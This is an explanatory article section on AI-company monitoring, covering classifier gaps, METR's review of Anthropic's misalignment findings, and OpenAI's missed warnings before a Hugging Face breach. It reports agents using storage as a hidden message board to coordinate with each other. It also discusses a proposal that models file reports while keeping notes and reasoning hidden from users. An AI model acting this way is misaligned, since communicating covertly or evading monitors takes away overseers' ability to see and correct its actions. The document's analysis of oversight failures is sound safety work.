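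### Automated monitoring

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists staff noticing odd behaviour during ordinary use as one of the company's safeguards, along with automated checks on its coding agents and on proposed code changes. Anthropic aims to expand the automated monitoring through a goal its Responsible Scaling Policy calls "eyes on everything". The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, "concerning behavior by insiders" (both human and AI), and training that conflicts with its published principles for its models.

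When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check, which is more than people can read. Software can read all of them, and its reports aren't held back by career worries or the assumption that a colleague has already reported the problem.

But the monitoring has had serious gaps, and the April incidents did not come to light until that review. Casar asked whether anyone at the company, or at the security firm Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before the review began, and complained that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. The company needs better detection if nobody noticed, and better reporting if someone noticed but did not report it.

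A gap can also last a long time because a broken monitor produces no alarms. A blog post about Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and finding it made the company's past risk from chemical and biological weapons look worse than it had thought.

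The same risk report concluded that misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because its models were not yet capable of such harm than because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

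Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Staff who read only the public report might have trusted the monitors more than METR did, and so felt less need to mention something odd.

Better monitoring also does little good if nobody connects the warnings. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had several chances to see what was happening:

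1. In late May, a team saw an agent using part of OpenAI's software storage as an improvised message board for communicating with other agents. OpenAI blocked the access it had found, but the team's observation went no further as a sign of something serious.
2. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the message board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
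3. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the storage system caused an outage. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* notes that the people leading the repair did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

People noticed the problem in May, and software detected it in June. Each group seems to have dealt only with the part it saw, and nobody connected the parts in time. A shared record that anyone could search for "message board" might have helped more than another monitor. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's plans to centralise its incident response, improve its alerts, and monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work.

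### Models that file reports

*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI safety, proposes that models working inside AI companies should report suspected misconduct they come across during other work, as an employee might. For example, an agent asked to speed up training software might discover that an outside account can open unreleased models and that the user who assigned the task has turned off the relevant alarms. The agent would send the evidence to the company's internal reporting channel without telling that user.

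The main argument for having models report concerns is that, as they do more of the research, employees may soon no longer read the code where a skipped test or hidden change would show up. Models also don't depend on a salary or a visa, which employees may fear losing if they report.

Models would need to be selective about what they report. In another of the essay's examples, a model sees that someone has removed three safety tests with the note "remove flaky tests". It checks further and finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report. A model that skipped this check could overwhelm the people who handle reports. If agents carried out a million harmless tasks a month and wrongly reported one in a thousand, investigators would receive 1,000 mistaken reports a month and could easily miss a handful of real ones.

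The proposal also conflicts with other safety measures. To avoid warning a suspect, the model would need to keep notes where the user cannot see them, and perhaps to hide some of its reasoning. A misaligned model could use the same privacy to plan something harmful. The essay's answer is to let monitors and the people who review reports read the notes, which works only if none of those people is the suspect.

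Developers have so far treated whistleblowing by models as a fault. Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in the essay, calls it unintended and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might come across apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing. A developer could start cautiously by letting models send reports only to an internal team, marking the reports as machine-made, and never disciplining anyone on the basis of such a report alone. It could also plant fake evidence in tests to measure how often the models are right.

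### Surveillance and willingness to speak

The logs used to detect a stolen model can also show who wrote to the compliance team, met a board member or looked up a whistleblower lawyer. Staff at OpenAI have reason to think about this after reported searches of internal messages for leakers. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that reporting by models would reduce privacy only slightly because companies already plan much broader monitoring. That may be true, but it would do little to reassure employees who object to the broader monitoring.

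There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring makes staff at AI developers less willing to report. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the public learned in June 2013 how much the US government monitored the internet. People seem to have avoided these articles even though reading them was legal and carried little obvious risk. Reporting a manager is riskier, so a similar effect at work is plausible.

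Suppose a company has 100 serious problems. Sixty leave traces in its logs, and the other 40 do not, as when a manager tells someone in a corridor to drop a concern. Staff report half of each kind. The company then adds monitors that independently catch 70% of the problems with traces.

| Situation | Found, with traces (of 60) | Found, without traces (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report 50%, no monitors | 30 | 20 | 50 |
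| Staff report 50%, with monitors | 51 | 20 | 71 |
| Staff report 30%, with monitors | 47 | 12 | 59 |
| Staff report 10%, with monitors | 44 | 4 | 48 |

On these invented numbers, monitoring increases the total number of problems found unless the share that staff report falls below about 14%. But any fall in reporting means finding fewer of the problems that leave no trace. These may include the worst ones, because senior people who want to hide something can avoid writing it down. The company would also be slow to notice the loss, since its monitors would be finding more problems than before.

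Aviation suggests that close monitoring and frequent reporting can coexist. Controllers watch aircraft on radar and recorders store what happens in the cockpit, yet pilots sent NASA more than 6,000 reports in February 2026. Monitoring may even encourage reporting, because a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude knows that a controller has probably seen it and that a report within 10 days can prevent a penalty.

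This incentive depends on keeping reports away from the people who punish employees. An AI developer could exclude its reporting channels from monitoring, forbid staff to search the logs for a reporter's identity, and record every search for independent review. It should also monitor executives as closely as everyone else. Anthropic recommends that the industry eventually have controls that even a company's chief executive cannot bypass, though it does not commit to achieving this alone. Without such limits, the employees with the most to report would have the most reason to avoid the company's systems, and monitoring would miss what they know.
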